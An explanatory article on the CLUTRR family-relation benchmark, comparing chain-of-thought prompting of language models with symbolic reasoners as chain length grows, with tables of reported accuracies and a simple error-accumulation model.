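# Chain-of-thought prompting and symbolic reasoning on family-relation questions of increasing length

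## Family-relation questions and how CLUTRR sets their length

A family-relation question gives a short story about relatives and asks how two of them are related, which the story never states directly. Researchers use such questions to test whether a computer system can combine facts. The rules are familiar (a brother's daughter is a niece), and researchers can lengthen a question without changing the kind of reasoning it requires. Language models make more mistakes as the number of facts to combine grows. One remedy is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out its steps. Another is to have an ordinary program combine the relations using explicit rules.

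Much of the evidence comes from a single benchmark, CLUTRR (Compositional Language Understanding and Text-based Relational Reasoning). Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) presented it at the EMNLP-IJCNLP conference in Hong Kong.

### One story solved by hand

In one of the benchmark's own examples, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett. Frank phones his brother Boyd, hoping to go out for some beers. Boyd goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. The question is how Jim is related to Brett.

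Most people see "grandson" quickly. Working it out step by step requires reading the facts from the sentences, finding the path that joins the two people, and composing the relations along it.

Reading the story gives three facts: Frank's father is Brett, Frank's brother is Boyd, and Boyd's son is Jim. The details about the park, the beers and the baseball aren't needed. In the notation used here, father(Frank, Brett) means "Frank's father is Brett", and the person named second always holds the role.

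No fact directly relates Brett to Jim, so the solver needs a path between them, and the only one runs from Brett through Frank and Boyd to Jim. The first step requires Brett's relation to Frank, but the story gives Frank's relation to Brett, father(Frank, Brett). Reversing a stated relation is called inversion. Here it also requires Brett's gender, because a father's child may be a son or a daughter. The word "his" in the story shows that Brett is male, so the result is son(Brett, Frank).

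Composition then takes two steps:

- son(Brett, Frank) and brother(Frank, Boyd) give son(Brett, Boyd).
- son(Brett, Boyd) and son(Boyd, Jim) give grandson(Brett, Jim).

Each line applies a composition rule, a rule giving the relation that results from two others. The full set of such rules for a set of relations is a composition table. The chain length, written k, is the number of stated relations that the solver must combine, so this story has k = 3. A chain of k relations needs k − 1 compositions. (Researchers also speak of "hops" or "clause length" for the same number.)

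The order of composition matters. If the solver starts from the other end, it correctly reduces Frank's brother's son to Frank's nephew, which leaves Brett's son's nephew. That person need not be Brett's grandson, since he could be the child of Frank's wife's brother. The label "nephew" omits that he is the son of Frank's brother, which the last step needed, and CLUTRR's rule list has no entry for a child's nephew. Even the successful order depends on the assumption that Frank and Boyd are not half-brothers. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they oversimplified kinship to keep the data manageable.

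The direction of a relation is also easy to get wrong. Jim is Brett's grandson and Brett is Jim's grandfather, so a solver who reverses the question gets a wrong answer from sound reasoning. Notation varies even within the CLUTRR paper. Its main text writes grandfatherOf with the grandfather first, while its rule list and the released data put the relative the relation names second. *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (Li and Minervini, 2022) reprints one record in which Donald's father is Michael, Michael's sister is Dorothy, and the answer is that Dorothy is Donald's aunt. The story's sentence refers to Dorothy's brother Michael, so the stored fact is already inverted to fit the path. A system working from the text has to do this inversion itself, unlike one that receives the stored facts.

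Sinha and colleagues need only 16 rules in their composition table because they write them without gender (child, sibling, grandchild and so on) and fill in the gender of the answer from the person it describes. In *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) wrote 92 rules by hand to cover 20 gendered relations. Twenty relations make 400 ordered pairs, so more than three quarters of that table is blank. Some pairs, like a brother's mother-in-law, have no everyday name, and others, like a son's nephew, have no single answer.

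### How CLUTRR builds a question

The CLUTRR generator runs the solution above in reverse. It first creates a random family of people with genders, parent–child links and marriages, within settings such as the maximum number of children per person. It then applies the composition rules repeatedly until the family graph (people as points, relations as labelled links) also includes the relations the rules imply, such as grandparent and aunt. Finally, it picks one relation from the graph as the hidden target, for example grandson(Brett, Jim).

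Next the generator replaces the target with facts that imply it. It replaces grandson(Brett, Jim) with son(Brett, Boyd) and son(Boyd, Jim), then replaces son(Brett, Boyd) with son(Brett, Frank) and brother(Frank, Boyd). Each replacement adds one fact to the chain. This is a variant of backward chaining. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020) explains that the usual form starts from a goal and works back through the rules until it reaches known facts. Sinha and colleagues' version runs for a fixed number of rounds, even after it has found a proof, because they want a chain of a chosen length rather than the shortest one.

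The last step is to put the facts into words. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, received sets of one, two or three facts and wrote a short story around each set. They had to mention every fact without giving away the implied one. Sinha and colleagues collected 6,016 of these paraphrases, about 19 for each possible set of facts, and kept the 79% that passed a review by other workers.

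People wrote stories only for chains of up to three facts, because the number of possible fact sets grows too fast with length and the quality of long paraphrases is hard to maintain. For longer chains, the generator joins short stories together and swaps in new names. In the Brett story, for example, the part about Frank, Brett and Boyd also appears in the data as a two-fact puzzle, and the baseball game comes from another paraphrase. A ten-fact story is therefore a series of short stories by different writers. As k rises, there are more sentences to read and more people to keep apart, but the individual sentences get no harder.

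Each story draws its names anew from a pool of 300 common English first names, so remembering how people were related in earlier stories doesn't help a system. The question is a pair of names, and the system picks their relation from a fixed list of labels. Sinha and colleagues list 22 relation words, from "son" to "sister-in-law", while Zhang and colleagues count 20.

People also find the longer questions harder, at least when they are in a hurry. Mechanical Turk workers, who spent an average of 83 seconds on each puzzle, answered 85% correctly at k = 2, 77% at k = 3, 48% at k = 4 and 41% at k = 6. Trained annotators with unlimited time, pen and paper took about six minutes per puzzle and got every one right. The hurried workers' scores fell with length even though they presumably knew what words like "niece" mean. A falling depth curve (accuracy plotted against chain length) therefore does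 not by itself show that a solver lacks the rules.

### Why length can vary while the rules stay fixed

The result of a composition is also a relation in the table, so it can be an input to the next composition. A solver can therefore use the same table for longer chains, with one composition at k = 2 and nine at k = 10.

A solver that memorises whole chains, by contrast, must learn many more of them as length grows. In *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning*, a workshop forerunner of the benchmark, Sinha, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) counted the distinct sequences of relations in a three-level family with three children per person. Ignoring gender, there were 20 sequences of length three, 305 of length five and 2,814 of length seven. They also trained a recurrent network, which processes text word by word, only on chains of length four. It scored 100%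 on new stories of length four, 48% at length five and zero at length six. Every sentence in that version came from a handful of templates, so difficult language cannot explain the drop.

These tests measure systematic generalisation, the ability to answer longer or new combinations correctly after learning from short ones. In the 2019 benchmark, training covers chains of two and three facts, or of two, three and four, with 5,000 stories for each length. Testing runs from k = 2 to k = 10, with 100 stories for each length. Sinha and colleagues also hold back 20% of the paraphrases and 10% of the possible fact combinations from training, so that even short test stories contain unfamiliar wording or combinations. They hold back no combinations at k = 2, because a system that never saw a given pair of relations could not be expected to know its rule. In principle, training therefore covers every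 rule, and the test is whether the system can reuse them.

Chain length is a good but imperfect way to control difficulty. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, point out that the generator's families have only three generations, so long chains necessarily contain a higher share of sibling links and may offer shortcuts. In one of their five-fact examples, Kenneth's wife is Stella, her son is Gregory, his son is Jim, Jim's brother is Adrian, and Adrian's brother is Juan. Juan is Kenneth's grandson, but so is Jim. The last two compositions don't change the answer, so a system that ignored them would still answer correctly. A ten-fact chain needs nine compositions and a two-fact chain needs one, but the longer chain is less than nine times as demanding if some of its compositions change nothing.

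### What the 2019 baselines found

Sinha and colleagues trained seven systems on the benchmark. Six received the story as text, and the seventh, a graph attention network, received a graph of the true relations behind the story. This type of network passes information along the links between people and learns from examples how to use that information to produce an answer.

On plain stories of two and three facts, the graph network scored 100%. The best text system, which fed the output of the pretrained language model BERT into a recurrent network, scored 67%. MAC, a network built for multi-step questions, scored 63%, and BERT with only a small classifier on top scored 37%. That last figure probably understates BERT's ability, since its internal weights were frozen.

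Accuracy fell for every system as the test chains got longer. Li and Minervini report accuracy in per cent at each length on the same released data, after training on k = 2 and 3. The middle column gives results for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which received the true relations as a list.

| k | Graph attention network (true relations) | LSTM (list of true relations) | MAC (story text) |
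|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| 3 | 96 | 96 | 67 |
| 4 | 89 | 97 | 40 |
| 5 | 73 | 96 | 38 |
| 6 | 57 | 88 | 30 |
| 7 | 44 | 81 | 31 |
| 8 | 43 | 77 | 29 |
| 9 | 46 | 66 | 35 |
| 10 | 39 | 62 | 32 |

With 100 test stories at each length, the small rises at k = 9 mean little. MAC starts about 30 points behind the graph network, drops sharply as soon as the chains are longer than any in training, and then stays near one-third accuracy, still above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 labels. The graph network starts with perfect accuracy and loses its lead gradually. At k = 10 it is ahead of MAC by seven points, and repeated runs of each system vary by about four points.

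The two problems appear at different points on the curve. Difficulty reading the text hurts the text systems from the start. Sinha and colleagues tested this by using the same small set of paraphrases in training and testing, which removes most of the difficulty of unfamiliar wording. The text systems then became competitive with the graph network, and they concluded that the main obstacle for those systems had been parsing unseen language. That seems right as an explanation of the gap between the two kinds of input, though they note that with so few paraphrases a system may also learn to exploit the wording.

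Difficulty reading text cannot explain the graph network's decline, because the network does not read text. It has to learn from examples how to compose relations, and what it learns does not generalize to ten facts. How well a model generalizes to longer chains depends heavily on its design and training. The LSTM still answered 62% correctly at k = 10, and 87% once training included chains of four, compared with 46% for the graph network and 32% for MAC under the same training. Part of the LSTM's advantage may be that the facts arrive in path order, so it does not have to search for the path. Li and Minervini describe such models as very sensitive to the order of their input.

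Some variants of CLUTRR add noise facts to test that search. Sinha and colleagues define three kinds of noise by how the extra facts attach to the chain. Supporting facts form another path between two people already on the chain, for example by stating that Frank's mother is Ann and Ann's son is Boyd. Irrelevant facts branch off from one of the two people in the question, such as a fact about Jim's sister. Disconnected facts are about people with no link to the chain. A graph network trained on clean stories fell from 100% to 24% when the test stories contained supporting facts, to 51% with irrelevant facts and to 80% with disconnected ones. It scored between 93% and 98% when trained on the same kind of noise it was tested on. Most text systems, however, did better with supporting or irrelevant facts than without them. One recurrent network rose from 58% to 76% with supporting facts. Sinha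 and colleagues suspect that the extra sentences revealed people's genders, which would raise scores without better reasoning about the chain.

The graph network in the 2019 result took symbolic input, but it held no composition table and applied no rule explicitly, so the result does not compare neural methods with symbolic ones. The network's decline on long chains counts against learned composition, but it does not show how a program with explicit rules would perform.

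Sinha and colleagues built CLUTRR for systems that learn from its training stories. *PBEBench* (2025) instead puts CLUTRR's questions to general-purpose language models, with a fixed prompt and no training on the task. Nobody controls what such a model has already seen, so there is no longer a cut-off between short training chains and long test chains. The model's depth curve shows how well it handles longer questions, which is a weaker finding than systematic generalisation in the strict sense.

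Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a language model to write intermediate steps before its answer. For the Brett story, the model might write that Frank is Brett's son, that Boyd is therefore also Brett's son, and that Jim is therefore Brett's grandson. The same model reads the story, finds the path of relations and composes them, all in ordinary sentences, and nothing outside the model checks that each step follows from the one before.

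A symbolic reasoner is a program that takes facts in a fixed notation and derives new ones only by explicit rules. Given correct facts, one clear path and a complete, correct table, it makes no more mistakes at k = 10 than at k = 2. It cannot take a story as input, so in a symbolic pipeline a language model first turns the text into facts.

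## How chain-of-thought prompting works through a chain, and how errors add up

With chain-of-thought prompting, a language model works out the whole solution in the text it writes. It writes a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the model's own earlier sentences. Those sentences serve as a working memory, so once the model has written that Boyd is Brett's son, it can use that sentence like a fact from the story.

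On a family-relation question, the model follows much the same steps as the hand solution of the Brett story. It restates the facts in path order, inverting relations where necessary. It then repeatedly replaces two neighbouring relations with their composition until one relation is left.

### A prompt that spells out the procedure

Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, wrote a prompt that makes these rounds explicit. It contains five worked examples, each with three relations. One begins "The relations on the path from Alan to Anthony are daughter, uncle, son" and asks what Anthony is to Alan. The worked answer combines the relations from the left:

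| Round | Rule written out | Relations left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | daughter, uncle, son |
| 1 | daughter's uncle is brother | brother, son |
| 2 | brother's son is nephew | nephew |

Each round ends with a line such as "So the relations are reduced to brother, son". A new path follows the five examples, and the model continues in the same format.

This version gives the model the path, so the model doesn't have to read a story or search for the path itself. Zhu and colleagues wrote a longer version for story text. In its Alan example, Anthony goes to the park with his father James, Annie takes her uncle James to the grocery store, and Alan spends Father's Day with his daughter Annie. The worked answer first lists the facts father(Anthony, James), uncle(Annie, James) and daughter(Alan, Annie). It then writes out the path from Alan through Annie and James to Anthony, which requires inverting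 father(Anthony, James) to son(James, Anthony). Finally, it reduces the relations as before.

Always combining the leftmost pair fixes the order, and it avoids the dead end in the Brett story, where starting from the other end left "son's nephew". A solver can still get stuck if no rule covers the leftmost pair. For example, a path that starts with father, brother, son reduces to "uncle, son", but none of the 98 rules that GPT-4 learned from CLUTRR in the same study covers an uncle's son. The solver would have to combine a different pair first.

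The rule in round 1 is also partly a convention. Alan's daughter's uncle could be Alan's wife's brother, which would make him Alan's brother-in-law. A model that answered "brother-in-law" would be marked wrong, even though the answer is defensible.

### Zero-shot, few-shot, self-consistency and least-to-most prompting

In zero-shot prompting, the user gives the question and an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", with no worked examples. In few-shot prompting, the user puts worked examples before the question. They show the model the format, the order of work and the expected relation words. The examples in the Alan prompt also supply nine composition rules.

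On questions with the path given, GPT-4 averaged 33.1% with the zero-shot prompt and 50.6% with the five examples. But the examples lowered the score of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 14.8% to 9.9%, according to *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (Zhu, 2024), a doctoral thesis that extends the study. Zhu suspects that heavy training to follow instructions weakened the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

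Self-consistency means generating several chains of thought for the same question and taking the most common answer. It helps when the wrong answers vary. If a model gets 46% of its chains right and the rest end in many different wrong relations, the right answer will usually be the most common. Self-consistency cannot correct a rule that the model gets wrong every time, because the chains then lead to the same wrong answer.

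In *Reasoning with Graphs*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several sampled answers, on puzzles that ask how many sisters Alice's brother has. GPT-4o scored 57% with chain-of-thought prompting but only 5% with self-consistency, close to the 7% it scored when asked directly. The sampled answers probably didn't include written steps, and GPT-4o got nearly all answers of that kind wrong.

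Least-to-most prompting splits a problem into smaller questions and solves them in order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested it on a task without kinship rules, joining the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". The chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts used the same two example lists, one of two words and one of three. For the three-word list, the chain-of-thought prompt named every last letter and then joined them, whereas the least-to-most prompt took the answer for the first two words and added the last letter of the third.

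Zhou and colleagues tested code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, on 500 word lists of each length. As the lists grew from four words to twelve, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 31.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and from 94.0% to 74.0% with least-to-most prompting. On average, each extra word therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about 11% with chain-of-thought prompting and about 3% with least-to-most. Using eight worked examples instead of two raised chain-of-thought accuracy at twelve words only to 38.4%.

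In most of the least-to-most errors, the model dropped or added a letter while joining the last letters. Few errors came from identifying a last letter incorrectly. A model can thus have all the information a task requires and still fail more often as the chain grows.

Least-to-most prompting helped less with family relations. Zhu and colleagues had the model generate and answer a separate question for each rule ("What is daughter's uncle?"), at three to five times the cost. GPT-4 scored 46.8%, slightly below its 50.6% with chain-of-thought prompting, and GPT-3.5 scored 24.1%, slightly above its 21.2%. One likely reason is that their chain-of-thought prompt already carries each result forward into the next step, which the letter-joining prompt did not. An error in the least-to-most prompt may also have lowered the scores. The published version includes the line "Daughter's uncle is mother",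 where the chain-of-thought prompt correctly has "brother", though the experiment may not have used that line.

### A simple model of accumulating errors

A short calculation shows how small error rates add up. Suppose a model reads each stated relation correctly, including any inversion, with probability r, and performs each composition correctly with probability c. Suppose also that mistakes are independent and that any mistake makes the answer wrong.

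To answer correctly, the model must read all k relations, which has probability r^k, and make all k − 1 compositions, which has probability c^(k−1). So:

accuracy = r^k × c^(k−1)

A perfect composer, such as a program with a complete composition table, has c = 1 and scores r^k. With r = 0.97 and c = 0.95, the results in per cent are:

| k | Perfect composer | Model that also composes | Gap in points |
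|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 | 89 | 5 |
| 4 | 89 | 76 | 13 |
| 6 | 83 | 64 | 19 |
| 8 | 78 | 55 | 24 |
| 10 | 74 | 46 | 27 |

At k = 2, the two solvers would be hard to tell apart on a 100-question test. At k = 10, the model that composes for itself answers fewer than half the questions correctly, although it still gets 95% of individual compositions right. The perfect composer also becomes less accurate as k grows, because any reading error makes its answer wrong.

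Each added relation multiplies the composing model's accuracy by r × c, here about 0.92. Swapping the two values, so that r = 0.95 and c = 0.97, gives the same rate of decline. We therefore cannot tell whether errors come from reading or composing just by plotting accuracy on story text against chain length. Supplying the true relations, as Sinha and colleagues did for their graph network, in effect sets r to 1.

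### Where the simple model fails

A model that makes a mistake can still give the correct label by luck. If it does so with probability g, overall accuracy is A + (1 − A)g, where A is the accuracy from the formula above. As chains grow, A approaches zero and accuracy levels off at g. In CLUTRR, g can be well above the 5% expected from random guessing, because first names usually reveal gender, which roughly halves the possible labels, and favouring common answers raises g further.

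Some mistakes don't change the final answer. If a model mistook Boyd for Brett's daughter, it could still correctly conclude that Boyd's son Jim is Brett's grandson. Errors can also cancel. Zhang and colleagues quote a chain of thought from GPT-3 in which Jeffrey is Gabrielle's son and William is both Gabrielle's grandson and Jeffrey's brother. These statements contradict each other, but the final answer, that William is Jeffrey's brother, was correct and received credit.

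A story may also be solvable in fewer steps than its chain length suggests. In a k = 6 example from Zhang and colleagues, James takes his grandson Davis to a baseball game, and Davis asks his brother Oliver to help fix a car. The question is what James is to Oliver. The other facts are unnecessary, because a brother's grandfather is one's own grandfather. GPT-3 got even this one composition wrong, answering "great-grandfather". In their k = 5 example, Melissa's sister is Annie and Annie's aunt is Evelyn, so a single composition again gives the answer.

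Errors are not independent either. A model with a wrong rule for a daughter's uncle will fail on most questions that need the rule, but the error won't affect its other answers. This makes average accuracy fall more slowly with chain length than the formula predicts. Suppose a model makes every composition correctly on half the questions and 90% of compositions correctly on the other half. With perfect reading, it scores 95% at k = 2, the same as a model with c = 0.95 on all questions. At k = 10, it scores 69% and the other model scores 63%.

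But length itself can raise the error rate at each step. Zhou and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting worked perfectly on lists as short as those in the prompt but began to fail on longer ones, so the error rate per word rose with length. A longer story likewise has more names to confuse and more sentences to search. However, models that write longer workings may notice a mistake and go back, whereas the formula treats every mistake as final.

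### Why GPT-3's flat curve was no sign of robustness

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3 on about 1,100 CLUTRR stories with k from 2 to 10. In the direct test, they ended the prompt with "So B is A's:", using the real names in place of the letters, and compared the first phrase of the reply with the correct label. In the zero-shot chain-of-thought test, they asked who B is to A, added "Let's think step by step", and checked all the replies by hand. GPT-3 scored 28.6% in the direct test and 25.6% in the chain-of-thought test.

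Asking for steps did not help, although the small gap between the scores is hard to interpret because the answers were marked differently. GPT-3 also often answered "stepdaughter" or "adopted son" where the label was "daughter" or "son".

Both depth curves were nearly flat. Zhang and colleagues suggest that story and chain length may have little effect on GPT-3's performance. A better explanation is that GPT-3 solved few questions of any length by composing relations. When Zhang and colleagues had it complete phrases such as "Mary's brother's daughter is her…" for every pair of relations, it got only 62% of the composition rules right. If c were 0.62 and GPT-3 made no reading errors, the simple model would predict 62% accuracy at k = 2 and about 1% at k = 10. GPT-3 scored well below the predictions on short chains and well above them on long ones, as one would expect if most of its correct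 answers were plausible guesses.

Accuracy can fall with chain length only if a system does well on short chains. GPT-3's accuracy did fall with length after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on CLUTRR's two- and three-fact stories. Evaluating a system therefore requires looking at how accurate it is at each length, as well as how quickly its accuracy falls.

In several of its written solutions, GPT-3 made a mistake before it had combined any relations. In one story with nine facts, Ethel has a son named Gordon, and Gino has a sister named Jami. GPT-3 wrote that Ethel was Gino's mother, which is not in the story, and concluded that Jami was Ethel's daughter-in-law. The correct answer was "niece".

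### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the path supplied

Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the relations along the path, in order, so the models did not have to extract them from text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, from which the number of questions at each length can be calculated. The last column shows results when the prompt also included a library of composition rules.

| k | Questions | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | GPT-3.5, five examples | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-4, five examples and library |
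|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 18 | 22 | 28 | 22 | 56 | 61 |
| 4 | 31 | 13 | 45 | 23 | 71 | 74 |
| 5 | 25 | 8 | 36 | 32 | 80 | 84 |
| 6 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 38 | 50 | 75 |
| 7 | 21 | 10 | 19 | 38 | 52 | 38 |
| 8 | 30 | 10 | 17 | 33 | 30 | 57 |
| 9 | 26 | 4 | 12 | 46 | 46 | 54 |
| 10 | 25 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Mean of the nine lengths | | 14.8 | 21.2 | 33.1 | 50.6 | 64.3 |

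The curves jump around because the 200 questions are spread over nine lengths, with very few at each. At k = 2, a single question changes the score by 12.5 points. Even with 25 questions, chance typically moves a score by about ten points. The table therefore doesn't show that five relations are easier for GPT-4 than two.

The results are steadier when the lengths are grouped. With five examples, GPT-4 answered 68% of questions correctly for k = 2 to 5 and 38% for k = 6 to 10, while GPT-3.5 fell from 34% to 16%. Both models lost accuracy on longer chains even though they had no story to read. GPT-4 showed no such decline with the zero-shot prompt, scoring 28% on the shorter chains and 34% on the longer ones. Zhu and colleagues marked an answer wrong if its last sentence named more than one relation, so worked examples may help partly by teaching the model to name only one relation there.

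No single value of c fits GPT-4's scores. With r = 1, the scores imply that c is 0.50 at k = 2, where there is only one composition, about 0.95 at k = 5, and about 0.84 at k = 10. Small samples explain much of the spread, but rules also differ in difficulty, and a short chain can depend entirely on a hard rule.

### Wrong rules, and what a rule library changes

Zhu and colleagues manually sorted the errors in a sample of 100 test answers. Wrong composition rules accounted for 65% of the chain-of-thought errors on CLUTRR.

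One remedy, called Hypotheses-to-Theories, builds a rule library from the model's own answers. GPT-4 first works through 2,000 training questions with two or three relations, writing out each rule it uses. A script then keeps the rules that occur at least twice and for which at least 70% of the answers containing them are correct. This test is noisy because a mistake in another step of the same answer also counts against a correct rule, but over many questions correct rules tend to score higher than incorrect ones. GPT-4's library contained 98 rules.

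At test time, the prompt includes the library and an instruction to use it where possible. GPT-4's average accuracy rose from 50.6% to 64.3%. These averages give each length equal weight, so the eight questions at k = 2 count as much as the 31 at k = 4. Four extra correct answers at k = 2 account for 5.6 of the 13.7 points gained. With each question weighted equally, the gain is 11 points, from 101 correct answers out of 200 to 123.

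Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the library helped only by showing GPT-4 which relation words to use. They replaced the conclusion of each rule with a random one, and GPT-4's score fell to 9.9%. GPT-4 therefore relied on the content of the rules, at least enough for wrong ones to mislead it.

GPT-4 could also fail to find the right rule when it was in the prompt, a lookup that a program does without error. It scored 57.1% with the rules in random order and 60.0% with them sorted. Reaching the full 64.3% required grouping the rules under labels for the two relations and asking GPT-4 to write those labels before the rule.

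GPT-3.5 gained even more from GPT-4's library. Its chain-of-thought score rose from 21.2% to 48.4%, nearly the level of GPT-4 without a library. So when the path was supplied, access to the rules explained much of the difference between the two models. On story text, GPT-3.5 improved only from 16.0% to 16.3% with a library, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its many other errors.

Reading was a much smaller obstacle for GPT-4 than for the 2019 text systems, which were held back mainly by the wording. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 scored 48.7% on story text, two points below its score with the path supplied. With the library, it scored 59.1% on story text. The samples are too small to measure precisely how much reading lowered its scores, but the wording was clearly not its main obstacle.

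The 65% figure needs care because a "wrong rule" can be a reasonable one that doesn't match CLUTRR's labels. Zhu and colleagues note that a grandmother's daughter may be either a mother or an aunt, but their library lists only "aunt". It also lists a granddaughter's father as a son, although he could be a son-in-law. GPT-4 learned these rules from questions with CLUTRR's answers attached, so the library gave it the benchmark's conventions along with correct kinship rules. Both may have contributed to the increase from four to eight correct answers at k = 2.

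Even with the library, GPT-4 got only 36% right at k = 10. The Edge Transformer, a neural network that Zhu and colleagues trained for this task, fell from 100% at k = 2 to the same 36% at k = 10, but its average of 71.8% was higher than GPT-4's.

### Longer chains from story text

Han and colleagues measured two later models on story text with k from 4 to 9, without worked examples. The percentages are consistent with samples of 107 to 190 questions at each length, so these curves are much steadier than those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the table, "Steps" means chain-of-thought prompting, "Split" means least-to-most prompting, and "Graph" means a method in which the model first writes down the family graph.

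| k | Claude 3 Sonnet: Direct | Steps | Split | Graph | GPT-4o: Direct | Steps | Split | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37 | 51 | 39 | 59 | 53 | 79 | 79 | 83 |
| 5 | 28 | 40 | 40 | 47 | 61 | 68 | 71 | 75 |
| 6 | 23 | 43 | 35 | 50 | 60 | 69 | 71 | 71 |
| 7 | 25 | 33 | 30 | 42 | 59 | 63 | 57 | 66 |
| 8 | 10 | 27 | 28 | 37 | 48 | 55 | 54 | 55 |
| 9 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 34 | 49 | 57 | 53 | 58 |

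Written steps helped both models at every length, which was not true of GPT-3. GPT-4o gained 26 points on the shortest chains (k = 4) and 3 to 9 points at every other length. Without steps, its accuracy stayed between 53% and 61% from k = 4 to k = 7, far higher than guessing would produce. The redundant sibling links that Curth and colleagues found in long CLUTRR chains may be part of the reason.

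In the graph method, the model lists every relation in both directions and checks whether the list is enough to answer the question. If not, it adds relations that it can infer and checks again, for at most five rounds. In one example, the path from Christian to Jeff had four relations. GPT-4o inferred that Jeff was Jason's child because Ruth was Jeff's parent and Ruth and Jason were both Stephanie's parents. This shortened the path to two relations. The inference assumes that Ruth had all her children with Jason, as CLUTRR's rules do.

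Averaged over all the questions, the graph method raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy from 37% with ordinary written steps to 46%, and GPT-4o's from 66% to 69%. The language model still makes every inference and does all the checking, so accuracy falls as the questions get longer. Newer models have higher baseline accuracy. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) quotes a CLUTRR score of 73.2% for GPT-5 when asked directly.

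The simple error model describes GPT-4o's results with written steps fairly well. Its accuracy fell from 79% at k = 4 to 57% at k = 9, so each added relation multiplied it by about 0.94. The formula gives almost exactly this decline if r is 0.97 and c is about 0.966, but also if r is 0.99 and c is about 0.947. A perfect composer working from GPT-4o's reading would score 76% at k = 9 in the first case and 91% in the second.

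## How a symbolic reasoner takes over the composition of relations

The perfect composer in that calculation is easy to build as a short program that looks up each pair of relations in a correct composition table. Several research groups have combined such a program with a language model, which reads the story and gives the program the facts. Their systems differ mainly in which component finds the path between the two people and where the rules come from.

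### One story through the whole pipeline

Chen and Ma (2026) built the simplest version in *Reason Popper-ly* as a baseline for another method. A language model lists the facts stated in the story. A program then turns them into a graph, searches it for a path between the two people in the question, and uses a composition table to reduce that path to one relation.

Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, give a CLUTRR story together with the facts that a model should extract from it. Verdie says goodbye to her dad, Henry, and goes next door with her sister, Amanda. Henry's daughter Amanda spends time in the city at the weekend, where she visits her grandfather, Kyle. The facts are:

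```
father(Verdie, Henry)
sister(Verdie, Amanda)
daughter(Henry, Amanda)
grandfather(Amanda, Kyle)
```

As before, the person named second holds the role. Suppose the question is how Verdie is related to Kyle. The program also needs each person's gender, which the model can take from names and pronouns. The rest is short:

```
facts, gender = language_model(story)

for each fact r(a, b):
    add link a → b with label r
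    add link b → a with label inverse(r, gender[a])

path = breadth_first_search(from Kyle, to Verdie)

result = first label on path
for each later label s on path:
    result = table[result, s]      # no entry: stop without an answer
return result
```

Each fact produces two links because the search may have to follow the relation in either direction. The fact grandfather(Amanda, Kyle) becomes a link from Amanda to Kyle labelled "grandfather" and one from Kyle to Amanda labelled "granddaughter", since Amanda is female. The reasoner finds the inverse relation with another lookup.

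Breadth-first search checks everyone one link away from the start, then everyone two links away, and so on, so it always finds a shortest path. From Kyle, it reaches Amanda through a link labeled "granddaughter" and then Verdie through one labeled "sister". A granddaughter's sister is a granddaughter, so Verdie is Kyle's granddaughter. A longer path runs through Henry, but it needs the table's entry for a granddaughter's father, who could be a son or a son-in-law.

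The last loop makes no errors at any length, provided the facts and rules are right. The result starts as the label of a single true link, so it correctly relates Kyle to the next person on the path. Each later step combines this correct result with another true label, and the correct table entry for the two gives the relation between Kyle and the following person. The result therefore stays correct at every step, so c is exactly 1 in the simple error model.

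The program can still stop without an answer if a pair of relations on the path has no entry in the table. The guarantee also covers only the steps after the model has read the text. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar pipeline for logic problems and likewise notes that the reasoning is sound as long as the model has translated the problem correctly.

Yang and colleagues' results on another benchmark, StepGame, support this. The task in StepGame is to work out where one object lies relative to another, given up to ten stated relations such as "C is above D at 2 o'clock". Their program composes the relations by adding coordinates. They checked 1,000 of its answers by hand, 100 at each length from one to ten, and found 108 that disagreed with the benchmark. In 107 cases the benchmark's label was wrong, and in the other GPT-3 had misread a position on a clock face, so none of the errors came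 from composing the relations at any length.

### Answer set programming with hand-written rules

For CLUTRR, Yang and colleagues' system, LLM-ASP, replaced the path search and the table with answer set programming, in which a person writes down facts and rules and a general-purpose solver works out what else must be true.

GPT-3 extracts facts from each story in the form relation("Person", "Person"). Its prompt lists 20 example relations and gives eight stories with the correct facts before the new story. A second prompt uses the same stories to extract genders. Yang and colleagues found that processing one sentence at a time usually works better, but GPT-3 receives each CLUTRR story whole because a sentence such as "His name is Henry" makes sense only with the sentence before it.

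The solver then combines GPT-3's facts with about 80 hand-written rules and constraints on family relations. The rule for nieces is:

```
niece(A, B) :- sibling(A, C), daughter(C, B).
```

The capital letters stand for any person, and the sign ":-" means "if". So A's niece is B if A has a sibling C and C has a daughter B. For the question about Verdie and Kyle, the solver needs these rules:

```
sibling(A, B)       :- sister(A, B).
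grandparent(A, B)   :- grandfather(A, B).
grandparent(A, B)   :- sibling(A, C), grandparent(C, B).
grandchild(A, B)    :- grandparent(B, A).
granddaughter(A, B) :- grandchild(A, B), female(B).
```

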